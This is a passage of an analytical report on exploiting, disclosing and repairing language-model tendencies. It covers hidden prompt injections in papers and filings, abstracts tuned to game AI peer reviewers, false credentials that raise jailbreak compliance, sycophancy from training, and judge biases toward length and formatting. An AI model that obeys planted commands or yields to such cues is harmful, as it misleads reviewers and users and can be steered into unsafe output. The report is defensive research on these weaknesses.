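Hidden commands appear in other documents too. Schneier (2025), in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, compares them to the instructions for screening software that job applicants had earlier hidden in their résumés. In a court case from August 2026, a plaintiff without a lawyer hid instructions in filings and, after getting caught, hid more (Masnick and Moody, *prompt injection*, a series of posts on Techdirt).

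These confirmed attacks are prompt injections, so they don't depend on which features of a paper a model rates highly. This matters for defence because a hidden command can be found. Lin recommends that journals compare the text stored in a file with the text visible in an image of the page, since a mismatch exposes white or microscopic letters. A journal can also ban hidden text without affecting honest authors. Neither measure would catch an author whose visible abstract happened to get a high rating from a model.

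### Visible text that suits the model

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, tested that kind of abstract. They took 80 rejected conference papers, half written by people and half by AI, and changed only the abstract, which makes up about 3.5% of a paper. A language model rewrote it in up to five rounds. In each round it usually produced four versions, an AI reviewer read each one six times, and the best version became the starting point for the next round. The process took about five minutes and cost a dollar.

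The researchers tried three strategies: rephrasing the abstract without changing its meaning, writing a new one from a summary of the paper, and exaggerating the paper's contribution. They then collected eight new reviews of each paper. They counted an attack as successful if the average rating rose by more than chance would easily explain. With the best of the three strategies, attacks succeeded on about 38% of papers. In those cases, ratings rose by 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and by 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini.

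The average gain across all the papers must be smaller, since those figures leave out the failures. Trying three strategies also makes it more likely that a paper passes by luck. If the researchers picked the best strategy using the same eight reviews, up to about 14% of papers could have passed with no real effect, but luck would still not explain most of the 38%. The researchers also report that more than 60% of papers improved at least slightly, but this is weak evidence, because with three attempts a majority could do so by chance.

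Writing a new abstract from a summary worked best, and that strategy was supposed to describe the paper faithfully, so an author wouldn't have to lie to benefit. Some of the gain may be deserved, if the new abstracts were clearer. But the AI reviewers' soundness scores also rose, even though the experiments and analyses hadn't changed.

Abstracts tuned to one reviewer often got higher ratings from other models too, and from the same model with different instructions. An author who doesn't know which model a reviewer uses might therefore still get a higher rating. BITE's edited answers, by contrast, usually failed with judges they hadn't been tuned to.

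Li and colleagues' study is a laboratory demonstration and doesn't show that any author has done this. But authors have a clear incentive to try. The traps at ICML show that some reviewers use models against the rules, and Lin notes that another conference, AAAI, now gives every paper an AI-generated review in addition to human reviews. AAAI's AI reviews contain no scores, so an author would have to influence their comments on the paper.

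Businesses have a similar incentive when customers ask an AI system what to buy. *Generative engine optimization* means writing web pages so that AI search tools are more likely to cite or recommend them. A seller might add an expert's endorsement to a product description, and a job applicant might copy the structure and vocabulary that a screening model seems to favour. The results on false "verified" notes and on BITE's edits make it plausible that such changes would help.

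Li and colleagues' effect sizes don't carry over to those settings. A shopping assistant may compare dozens of products and see their prices and customer reviews, so a better description might move a product up the list without changing what anyone buys. Competitors can also revise their pages, which would reduce the advantage. A useful experiment would change one product's description, keep the product, its price and its competitors the same, and measure how often the assistant recommended the product.

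### When adaptation becomes deception

Writers have always adapted to their readers. An applicant who changes "ran the till" to "operated point-of-sale systems" to match the job advert is still telling the truth, and it makes little difference whether the employer or a program reads the application first. Claiming a qualification they don't have is a lie in either case. Hidden text is deceptive even if every word is true, because the model reads text that the person doesn't know is there.

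Harder cases involve true, visible text that the author chose by testing it repeatedly on a judge. There is a reasonable case for allowing this. Researchers with experienced colleagues already get help with their abstracts, and a tool that costs a dollar could give others some of the same advantage. A rule against it would also be hard to apply because authors use the same models to correct their English.

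Tuning abstracts to raise their scores harms the people who rely on those scores. If every author did it, ratings would rise without the papers getting any better, and an author who refused would look worse. But this is mainly a reason for organisers not to rely on a judge that changes its rating so easily. Blaming authors for true statements that their readers can see would be unfair, and would probably deter only the more scrupulous ones.

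By this standard, Meta was entitled to make a chatbot that people enjoyed talking to. The problem was that many users thought the ranking applied to a model they could download, and the word "Experimental" in the name wasn't enough to clear up the mistake.

### Why exploitation is hard to observe

None of these confirmed cases involves someone exploiting a language model's own tendency to defer, agree or reward style. This is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because they would be much harder to identify. An investigator would have to show that a cue was present, that someone added it to influence the model, and that it changed the result. Finding a hidden command is nearly enough to show the first two. If the cue is a confident sentence in an abstract, the investigator couldn't prove intent or effect unless the author had kept the earlier drafts and the scores they received.

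Private conversations are even harder to assess because a persuasive prompt looks like ordinary conversation, and the company that runs the model usually can't check whether the user really is a chemist. It also can't tell from one reply whether that claim affected the answer, since models in the persuasion experiment often answered the stranger too.

The attacker may not leave other traces either. Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that people may not need computer security expertise to get models to misbehave, so there may be no special software or unusual text to look for. By contrast, the sleuth who found the command in the graph searched the file for the word "Ignore".

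A company could look for patterns across conversations, such as an account that repeats a request while claiming to be a nurse, then a teacher, then a police officer. That pattern would be much better evidence of intent than any single message. However, an attacker could avoid detection by spreading the attempts over several accounts, and curious users might switch roles for fun.

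## How much does a published list of tendencies help an attacker?

A bias catalogue that only names familiar tendencies, such as deference to experts, probably gives attackers little that they couldn't guess. It helps them more if it ranks the cues that work on a particular model or comes with software that applies them. Publication can also leave attackers worse off than before if it prompts developers to fix the tendencies. The best data on disclosure are about software flaws, which differ from model tendencies in ways that affect how much disclosure helps attackers.

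### When openness helps security

Many programmers say there is no security through obscurity, meaning that a system is safe only if it can withstand attackers who know how it works. But armies don't publish maps of their minefields. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) tries to explain when each side is right. Swire's example is a pit hidden under leaves, which may stop the first trespasser, but not one who comes back or whose friends have posted its location online. Secrecy is therefore a weak defence when attacks are easy to repeat and attackers learn from each attempt and share what they learn.

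A chatbot user can do all of this. Someone who submits a paper to a conference or plants a false claim on a web page usually can't, because they get little or no feedback. A published list of tendencies therefore helps these adversaries more than it helps chatbot users, since secrecy would have hindered them more.

Swire notes that defenders can change their defenses between attacks, for example by digging new pits. A conference could similarly change the model that reviews papers, since automated judges differ in the features they reward.

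In a later article, Swire sorted disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarizes the article and lists the four resulting cases. On the open-source view, disclosure mainly helps defenders, and on the military view, it mainly helps attackers. Disclosure helps both sides in the case Swire calls information sharing, and neither side in the case he calls the public domain.

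The fact that models defer to experts is by now close to the public domain. A table of which cue works best on which model is closer to information sharing, so we need to know whether attackers or defenders gain more from it. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) points out that Swire's scheme ranks each effect only as high or low, so the scheme can't settle that alone. Swire wrote in a mailing-list post that the decision in each case depends on the size of the effects.

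According to the summary, disclosure helps defenders more when a system has many outside users, nobody can warn them without also alerting attackers, and nobody has the authority to make them protect themselves. Teachers who grade essays with an automated judge fit this description, but the few companies that train the most popular models don't, because a researcher can contact them privately.

### Whether attackers would have the knowledge anyway

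Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask when publishing AI research helps people misuse it. They were responding to a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics replied with arguments from computer security, and two master's students built their own version to show that holding the model back was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe think these arguments often hold for software flaws but may not hold for AI. They list the factors that determine when publication helps misuse, beginning with what attackers would know without it.

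Attackers can discover many tendencies for themselves. Psychologists have written about persuasion for decades, and anyone with an account can type a false credential and see how the model responds. They can also learn from each other. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) notes that people post many jailbreaks on social media.

Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attackers, who need the least help. They also reject the excuse that another team would soon publish the same result, and say researchers should ask what policy they would want the whole field to follow. That question matters for research on model biases, because one more paper may give an attacker little extra help, but the whole collection is much more useful than any single study.

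An attacker may also know how to persuade people without knowing how a model will respond. Few attackers would have guessed that posing as a sister in the drug experiment would raise compliance by more than twice as many points as posing as a famous chemist.

Attackers also have to be able to use what they read. A paper on enriching uranium is of little use without a large industrial plant, but someone who learns that models defer to professors can exploit that by typing a sentence. Attackers can sometimes also exploit work meant for defenders. Researchers built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, and a detector for its output. When they removed the articles the detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect.

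Publication helps most in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone" of attackers who can apply the knowledge but couldn't discover it themselves. Few attackers are in this zone for false credentials, because almost anyone could think of claiming one. More are in it for the preferences of an automated judge that contestants can't query. Any writer can add italics, but few would guess that automated judges tend to reward them.

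### What defenders can do with the same knowledge

Defenders may already know about a tendency too, because large developers have the staff and computing power to find their models' tendencies before anyone else does. In that case they learn nothing new from a paper, though it might embarrass them into acting. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* reports no good data showing that embarrassment makes software companies produce more secure products.

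Publication can also get more people working on a solution. For example, AlpacaEval's designers added a length correction after it became clear that models could exploit the judge's preference for long answers.

The benefit then depends on whether an effective fix exists and how quickly it can spread. Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks, and many computers install the patch automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a discovery from 2003, when a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one, and locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible. The only complete remedy he could offer was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand all over the world.

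Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI misuse to be harder to fix than software vulnerabilities, because it often exploits ordinary social habits. For example, criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. This works because people recognise each other by voice, a habit nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

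Their argument applies only partly to model tendencies. The weakness is in the model, and the developer can try to change it. If the model runs on the developer's servers, a change can reach every user at once, but people who have downloaded an open model may keep the old version for years.

But changing a model is usually harder than patching a program. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that a fix may mean retraining the model, altering its design or redefining its purpose. Some tendencies are also useful. A model that stopped trusting credible sources would be harder to mislead but worse at its tasks.

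### What a list saves an attacker

A published list of results can save attackers a lot of testing. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a false credential raises compliance from 25% to 35%, as it did in the drug experiment. By a standard calculation, they would need about 330 conversations with the credential and 330 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing 40 persuasion techniques this way, each against its own control, would take more than 26,000 conversations.

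Lists also give automated attacks ready-made options. All of BITE's edits, for example, come from published research on bias. Yang and colleagues have released the code, so a contestant could run the attack without reading any of that research. Lists of persuasion techniques are useful even to people who can't run code, because the cues are ordinary sentences.

Research on software shows that publishing details of security flaws can increase attacks. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared flaws that researchers disclosed in full with flaws they disclosed in a more limited way. After full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more of their potential targets. Computer Weekly's *Publishing exploit code does more harm than good says report* describes an analysis by the security company Kenna, which found that attackers had an average advantage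 of 98 days when working attack code came out before a patch.

The first months after disclosure may matter most. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* cites earlier work in which the total number of attacks on a flaw grew roughly with the square root of the time since then. If so, half of the first year's attacks happen in the first three months.

These results may overstate the danger of publishing a model's tendencies. A persuasive cue only changes the odds that a model does what the attacker wants, and the effect differs between models. It is therefore less dependable than attack code, which is likely to work on other copies of the same program because they normally share the flaw. Edits tuned to one automated judge similarly transfer poorly to others, and newer models sometimes detect a tactic that worked on older ones. An attacker may therefore have to test the items on a general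 list anyway, so the list saves less work.

Many attackers don't need published measurements. Someone who wants a single answer can often keep asking until the model gives it. Precise effect sizes are more useful to someone planning thousands of attempts, but that person is also better able to run the tests themselves. A list probably most helps contestants who can't practise on the model judging them, especially if the results are recent and specific to that model.

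### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how a repair can offset the harm from publication. Attackers make 1,000 attempts a month to exploit a tendency, and 40% of the attempts succeed. After researchers publish the tendency, the success rate rises to 48%. Three months later, the developer repairs the model and the rate falls to 25%.

Before publication, attackers had 400 successes a month. They then have 480 a month for three months, or 240 extra in total. After the repair they have 250 a month, which is 150 fewer than at the start. The time needed to offset the extra successes is

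240 / 150 = 1.6 months

after the repair, or 4.6 months after publication. Without a repair, the extra successes are never offset and keep growing by 80 a month.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Extra successes before the repair | Fewer successes per month after it | Months to offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 150 | 1.6 |
| Publication raises the rate only to 44% | 120 | 150 | 0.8 |
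| The repair lowers the rate only to 36% | 240 | 40 | 6 |
| Publication also raises attempts to 1,300 a month | 672 | 75 | 9 |
| The developer makes no repair | No limit | None | Never |

Publicity that attracts new attackers can therefore do more harm than better technique does. In the fourth row, the success rates are the same as in the original example, but offsetting the damage takes more than five times as long. A study that measured only a cue's effect on the success rate would miss the harm from additional attackers.

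All the rows with a repair assume that the developer would never have made it without the publication. If the developer would have found the tendency anyway, the only benefit of publication is an earlier repair. With the original numbers, publication has to bring the repair forward by at least 1.6 months to do more good than harm.

The example also counts every success as equally harmful. The 240 extra successes may do little damage if publication mostly attracts people who want to post a funny screenshot. But if it attracts people who want to harm someone, preventing an equal number of other successes may not make up for the harm. The example also leaves out users, who might rely less on the model's outputs once they know about the tendency.

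### How much detail to publish

Researchers can publish some parts of their work and withhold others. Shevlane and Dafoe distinguish between basic results, detailed results, code, data, trained models and easy-to-use tools, each of which helps different people.

Publishing only a tendency's name helps attackers least, but it may not help defenders much either. A teacher who reads that automated judges favour long essays can't tell whether length adds a tenth of a point or two points to a grade, so the teacher might ignore a serious bias or distrust every long essay.

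Publishing the size of the effect solves this problem but also shows attackers which cues to try first. Researchers could make the list less useful to attackers by publishing averages across several models and giving each developer the detailed results for its own model. Averages would suit readers who don't know which model produced an output. But a school choosing between two judges would lack useful information about each one, and the average might not describe either of them well.

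Publishing exact prompts and code lets other researchers check a result. This matters because incidental wording can change the outcome, and readers can't judge whether a control is well matched without seeing it. But Shevlane and Dafoe expect code to be especially useful to less capable attackers, because more capable ones could reconstruct it from the paper.

One compromise is to share the riskier material privately at first. Grover's developers gave its largest version only to researchers who asked by email for several months, then released it to everyone. Researchers can also publish prompts that use the same cue on a harmless task, such as answering trivia. Other teams could then test the cue without a prompt that elicits dangerous information, although an attacker might still be able to adapt the published prompt.

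### Telling the developer first

Computer security researchers who find a flaw commonly tell the company and give it time to prepare a fix before they tell the public, a practice called *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. Cattell and colleagues propose a similar process for AI, covering flaws such as bias that don't fit the usual definition of a security vulnerability.

In the worked example, waiting to publish until the repair is ready would avoid the 240 extra successful attacks. But without public pressure the developer might take longer, and each month of delay would allow 150 successful attacks that the repair could have prevented. Waiting is therefore better only if it delays the repair by less than 1.6 months. Users also go without a warning in the meantime.

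Companies may not have enough reason to hurry. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* summarises a later article in which Swire argues that a company considers its competitive position as well as security, and may disclose much less than would be best for society. A fixed publication date would limit how long a developer could delay. Someone who discussed GPT-2 with Shevlane and Dafoe put the usual delay for software flaws at around one month. That may be too short if the developer has to retrain a model.

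A tendency is also harder to report than a software flaw. Cattell and colleagues point out that people expect models to make some mistakes. The maker of a spam filter learns very little from one missed spam email, whereas an easy way to get past the filter is worth reporting. By the same reasoning, a developer learns little from one flattering reply. The developer needs repeated trials with a matched control, and the model version that produced them. Even then, a company that runs a model on its own servers can change it without telling users, after which nobody outside the company can reproduce the result.

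Longpre and colleagues define a flaw broadly, drawing partly on a 2025 paper by Longpre and others about reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. The definition covers any conditions or behaviour that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, so many exploitable tendencies would fit. They surveyed 12 reporting systems and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could affect several companies' models. Only three of the systems accept anonymous reports.

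Tendencies are particularly hard to report because models from different companies often share them, as they did in the drug experiment, and a researcher would have to find and complete a separate form for each company. Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to send one report to several developers and coordinating bodies. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests coordination centres where a company could subscribe to reports about its own models. A central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, which is one reason FLARE-AI doesn't keep copies of reports.

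Developers' current policies focus on more dramatic failures. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public programme that pays for reports of safety problems but excludes jailbreaks. It covers third-party text that hijacks a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time and makes the agent do something harmful or leak sensitive information. A planted closing time labelled "verified" probably wouldn't qualify, however often the model accepted it. OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations from its policy on assigning CVE numbers, the public identifiers companies use to track software flaws.

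The largest rewards come with restrictions on publication and are for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of requests. In July, OpenAI (2026) raised its reward to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats its biological safety tests, and participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. According to Claude Help Center's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), Anthropic pays up to $35,000 in a similar programme, and participants need its consent to publish a jailbreak, even one it has already fixed.

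Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) is more favourable to publication. It supports researchers' right to publish the vulnerabilities they find, and asks them to coordinate the timing and report a shared vulnerability separately to each affected company. But the policy covers ordinary software flaws and excludes problems with a model's responses, for which it gives an email address. It is unclear, then, whether the promise about publication would protect someone who reported a tendency.

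The chemist result would not fit any of these programmes well, because a ten-point rise in compliance is far short of a universal jailbreak. The people who found the result could email each company, but they would have to decide for themselves how long to wait before publishing and how much detail to include.

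## Can developers remove a tendency once it is known?

Developers can weaken some known tendencies, but the repairs that researchers have measured are partial and often have side effects. The worked example in the previous section assumed that a developer could cut an attack's success rate from 40% to 25%. If publishing findings regularly leads to repairs like that, it benefits even users who never read them.

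A developer can put a filter in front of the model, change the instructions the model receives, or retrain it. Filters and instructions are quick to change, but they leave the tendency in place. Retraining can change the tendency, but it can also change behaviour the developer wanted to keep.

### Detecting attacks with a list of techniques

Giarrusso and colleagues tested whether their taxonomy of jailbreaks helps a filter recognise attacks. The attacks came from 48 master's students in Rome, who each spent two hours trying to make a small Italian-English model misbehave. The students produced 1,364 conversations, 185 of which succeeded. Attacks that used persuasion, often alongside other techniques, succeeded 14.4% of the time, compared with 6.4% for plain requests.

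The researchers showed GPT-5 the students' side of 91 successful attacks and asked it to name the jailbreak technique or answer that the conversation was benign. It recognised 60 of the attacks (65.9%) without the taxonomy and 71 (78.0%) with the taxonomy in its instructions. The taxonomy helped it catch 13 attacks it had missed and made it miss two it had caught. If the taxonomy made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

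The experiment could not measure false alarms, because every conversation in it was an attack. A detector that called everything a jailbreak would have scored 100%. Giarrusso and colleagues consider false alarms less serious than missed attacks, since they only block harmless prompts. But most people who use a chatbot are presumably not attacking it, so even a small increase in false alarms could affect many of them. As an invented example, suppose one conversation in 1,000 is an attack and the taxonomy raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 2%. In 100,000 conversations, the filter would catch about 12 more of the 100 attacks and flag about 1,000 more harmless conversations.

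The taxonomy may work partly by making GPT-5 more suspicious in general. In another test, GPT-5 had to identify the techniques in each attack. Even at the taxonomy's broadest level, it found an average of only 26% of them with the taxonomy and 22% without it. A matched control could test for general suspicion by replacing the taxonomy with a general warning of the same length and including honest conversations. The researchers also refined the taxonomy using attacks from the same competition, so it may fit those attacks better than new ones.

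### Two kinds of sycophancy with different origins

Knowing which stage of training produces sycophancy helps developers reduce it by retraining a model. Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models from five lineages. A lineage runs from the *base model*, which has only been through pre-training, to the version the developer releases. They gave each version multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to each option.

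They separated how far a claim moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer. They measured firmness as

gap = log(probability of own answer / probability of suggested answer)

A user's suggestion shrinks the gap between the log probabilities of the model's own answer and the suggested one. The size of this reduction is called the *push*, and the model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model gives its own answer a probability of 70% and the suggested one 20%, a gap of about 1.3 in natural logs. After further training, the probabilities are 98% and 1%, a gap of about 4.6. If the push is 1.5 for the base model and 3 for the trained model, only the base model switches, even though the trained model's push is twice as large.

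Training after the base stage made the typical margin by which the models favored their own answers about two to twenty times as large, but their accuracy usually rose by only a few points. Counting changed answers can therefore make a model look less sycophantic when it has only become more confident. The larger margin also makes wrong answers harder to correct.

Every base model already deferred somewhat to a claim that came with the question. Some of this was not deference to a person, because mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of attributing it to a professor.

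Giving way to an objection had a different origin. After a model answered, the user asked whether it was sure and said they didn't think the answer was right, without giving a reason or an alternative. The three base models the researchers could test mostly kept their answers. The released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. In every comparison the researchers could make, the later version gave way more often than its base model.

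Naming an alternative was more effective. When the user replied that they thought a different option was right, the later versions switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. When the user included the same sentence with the question, the models chose that option on 12% to 52%. For several models, how confident they had been in their answer made almost no difference, so Yao and colleagues call this compliance rather than a response to evidence.

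### What the origins imply for retraining

If a model learns to give way to objections during post-training, its developer can look for a training method that doesn't teach this. Some evidence suggests that such methods exist. The released version of Qwen2.5 switched to the user's alternative on only about a quarter of its firmest answers, while OLMo 2 switched on all of its own. The training stages responsible differ between models. In the Tülu 3 models, the tendency to give way to a bare objection was strongest after instruction tuning, and preference training reduced it. In OLMo 2, the tendency increased at every stage.

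Deference to claims is harder to remove because models acquire it in pre-training, and developers wouldn't want to remove all of it. Yao and colleagues would like a model to keep a firm answer when someone merely objects, give more weight to credible sources, and yield more readily when it was unsure at first. None of the 13 versions did all three, but some versions showed each behaviour, so a better training method might produce a model that does all three.

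*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026), a larger study, complicates the account of where models' tendency to give way comes from. It followed 30 model lineages through 741 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. The researchers used short moral stories and wrote the model's initial verdict for it. They then measured how much more often the model dropped that verdict after the user disagreed than after a neutral remark.

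In most lineages, models already yielded to a user's opposing opinion before instruction tuning and preference training. Later training changed the rate by a median of 11 percentage points, sometimes up and sometimes down. In OLMo 3 7B, the effect of a user's opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 points late in pre-training, when the developers introduced data containing instructions.

The studies may disagree because a model might defend an answer it chose more firmly than one somebody wrote for it. Yao and colleagues also tested fewer lineages and used factual questions. Either way, a developer who changes only the later stages may start too late for some models.

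Huang and Cai also found that models trained from the same base yield to opposing opinions on different questions. In one story, someone puts peanuts in cookies for a friend who has a deadly nut allergy. When an opposing opinion was added, Hermes 3's chance of abandoning its verdict rose from 12% to 94%. For Meta's own chat model, which has the same base, the chance rose only from 49% to 60%. A developer therefore has to retest individual questions after retraining, because the average can stay the same while the vulnerable questions change.

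A list of the questions on which one model gives way most may be less useful to an attacker against a different model. When the list came from Tülu 3 70B's own previous training stage, 90% of its questions were among the fifth on which the released model gave way most. When it came from a different model with the same base, 50% were, compared with the 20% expected from random choice.

### Withdrawing an update

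A company that notices a problem soon enough can return to an earlier version of a model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it, after users complained that the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. Withdrawal is fast and needs no new training, but it doesn't remove any sycophancy that was already in the earlier version.

It also helped that the problem was easy to notice, since many users can recognise absurd praise. But nobody would notice from a single conversation that a model had become ten percentage points more likely to answer a user who claims to be a chemist. Developers need controlled measurements to find changes like that, and they can learn what to measure from published studies.

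### Better instructions for a judge

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine ways of using automated judges, including a plain prompt as the baseline. In another, the judge reasons step by step before giving a verdict. A combined method adds scoring on five criteria and runs the comparison twice, with the answers in opposite orders. If the two verdicts disagree, the result is a tie.

Soumik tested five judges on 400 everyday pairs of answers that people had already compared and about 200 trick pairs. In each trick pair, one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal. The table shows how often the judges agreed with the human or reference verdict.

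| Judge | Everyday: plain | Everyday: reasoning | Everyday: combined | Trick: plain | Trick: reasoning | Trick: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
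| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% |

On everyday pairs, the combined method raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement by 11.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5. Both gains are too large to attribute to chance, even allowing for the 20 combinations of judge and method that Soumik compared. The method calls the judge twice instead of once and cost about $0.001 per comparison with Gemini and $0.015 with Claude. Gemini also did slightly better, despite its smaller gain.

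On trick pairs, the combined method made three of the judges much worse. It calls a tie when the verdicts differ, which is reasonable for everyday pairs, since people had called 24% of them ties, but always wrong when one answer is clearly better. Reasoning alone didn't lower any judge's score on either set, and it raised Claude's by 13 points on the trick pairs.

A judge can also agree more closely with people and still be biased. Soumik measured bias towards formatting separately, using 50 pairs that presented the same content in plain prose and with formatting such as headings and bullet points. The score is the share of verdicts for the formatted version minus the share for the plain one. Claude scored 0.68 with the plain prompt and 0.49 with reasoning, but 0.73 with the combined method, which had improved its agreement with people the most. The rise from 0.68 to 0.73 may be chance, but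 there is no sign that the combined method reduced this bias.

The results for length are similar. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o showed almost no preference between a short answer and a padded version of it, with a score of −0.04 on the same kind of scale. With the combined method, the score rose to 0.28 in favour of the longer answer. An organiser who chose a method only by its agreement with people could adopt the combined method and make padding more effective.

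Some preference for formatting may be justified. Two people who looked at 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time, but one of them was Soumik, and the two often disagreed. On the same pairs, four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. All five judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may have different biases.

### Training a judge to ignore style

Developers can target a particular cue by retraining the judge, the model that compares answers. They take a good answer and a worse one, add a cue such as a citation or a confident tone to the worse one, and train the judge to keep preferring the good one. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) cover 12 kinds of bias in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*. In their example of authority bias, an answer wrongly claims that 0.11 is greater than 0.9 and cites an invented book on the ordering of numbers. They report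 that the training reduced the biases and largely preserved the judges' general ability.

These researchers used a catalogue of biases to train judges against them, much as BITE's developers used one to build an attack. But the same 12 bias types define both the training and the benchmark, so a good score on the benchmark is weak evidence that a judge would resist a cue that isn't on the list.

Software can also help developers find more of these tendencies. *RewardExplainer* (2026) examined 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model and identified six cues that the model seemed to overvalue, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Further training based on such cues made reward models more robust to them. Fixing a reward model could also improve the chat models trained with it, since they are less likely to learn padding if the reward model no longer favors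 it.

In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter judge model in three stages. It learned first to apply stated criteria, then to give verdicts that don't depend on the answers' order, length or formatting, and finally to give consistent verdicts whether it scored answers separately or compared them. Its agreement with human verdicts on one test set rose from 69.6% to 76.8%.

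Most of that gain didn't come from the stage aimed at bias. When the researchers left that stage out, agreement was still 75.7%. On two other test sets, leaving it out lowered the score by between one and about three points. The paper doesn't report a separate score for style bias, so we can't tell how much less FairJudge rewards a long or heavily formatted answer. The researchers took the preferred verdicts for the bias stage from a stronger judge, so FairJudge may have learned some of that judge's biases.

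FairJudge takes little compute to run once it is trained. On a single consumer graphics card, it made 1,000 evaluations in about 17 minutes with written reasoning and in 79 seconds without. But most teachers and conference organisers who rent a commercial judge can't build the training data and train the model themselves.

### What a repair can take away

Many cues are useful when genuine. A real nurse has good reasons to ask about dangerous doses, and a correction from a user is often right. If developers made a model ignore credentials, impostors would gain nothing by lying about them, but the nurse might not get an answer. A hospital could avoid this trade-off by giving its staff verified accounts, so the model doesn't have to rely on what they claim.

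As earlier examples showed, a model that refuses misleading requests may also refuse reasonable ones, and one that resists false suggestions may also ignore correct ones. Researchers would miss both problems if they reported only the fall in successful attacks, a measure on which even a useless model that refuses everything would do well.

A judge can also overcorrect, since a longer answer may be more complete and a citation may be real. The best response to the invented book about numbers is to check whether it exists. A judge that learned to ignore all citations would give real sources no more credit than invented ones. Developers could test for overcorrection by adding useful detail or a real source to an answer and checking that its score still rises.

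### Attackers who adapt

Researchers mostly evaluated these repairs with tests that didn't adapt to them. The students in Rome attacked a model without the GPT-5 detector in front of it, so they had no reason to disguise their techniques. Yao and colleagues used scripted objections. The trick pairs for judges are adversarial, but nobody rewrote them after seeing which ones the improved judges got right. FairJudge's tests didn't include a contestant who adjusted an answer after seeing its score.

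Fixed tests probably make repairs look better than they are. In the earlier experiment with persistent users, challenges that responded to the model's replies worked better than scripted ones. An attacker could also make cues harder for newer reasoning models to notice, as Meincke and colleagues did, or read a published taxonomy to learn what a detector looks for.

An adaptive test is feasible with existing tools. Researchers could let BITE make 25 attempts against the same judge before and after retraining, then score the final answers again to remove gains due to luck. If BITE did much worse after the repair, the judge would have become harder to manipulate in general. If it did just as well by switching to different edits, the repair would have covered only the cues on the list. For persuasion, they could repeat the students' competition with the detector on and include a group of honest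 users to count false alarms.

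## Can users correct for known tendencies when someone is exploiting them?

Users can partly correct for a known tendency, but they do worse when someone is exploiting it than in ordinary use. Developers' fixes are partial, so users have to do some of the correcting themselves. They can discount an answer if they know how often the model is wrong, but an adversary can change that rate. In experiments, warnings made people trust an agreeable chatbot slightly less but did not clearly change what they concluded from its advice. Warnings about chatbots that argue for a political position seem to have worked better, though the difference in effectiveness may be smaller than it looks.

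### A discount that depends on ordinary inputs

As an example with invented numbers, suppose people use a model to check claims, half of which are true. The model normally endorses 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. When a claim comes with a leading cue, such as a remark that an expert has already confirmed it, those rates rise to 95% and 50%. A fifth of both the true and the false claims carry the cue.

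Out of 1,000 such claims, the model endorses 455 true ones and 90 false ones. The share of endorsements that are right is

455 / (455 + 90) = 83.5%

A careful user could learn this figure by checking a sample of endorsements, then give each new one about that much weight.

Now suppose that an adversary supplies the claims. The adversary adds the cue every time, and only a tenth of the claims are true, since people with true claims have less need to manipulate anyone. Out of 1,000 claims, the model endorses 95 true ones and 450 false ones, so the share that are right is

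95 / (95 + 450) = 17.4%

The user's discount is now badly wrong, although the model hasn't changed. With these numbers, the model endorses 545 of 1,000 claims in both cases, so a user who counted how often it agreed would notice nothing unusual.

The adversary has changed two things, and each does some of the damage:

| Claims that are true | Claims that carry the cue | Endorsements that are right |
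|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 83.5% |
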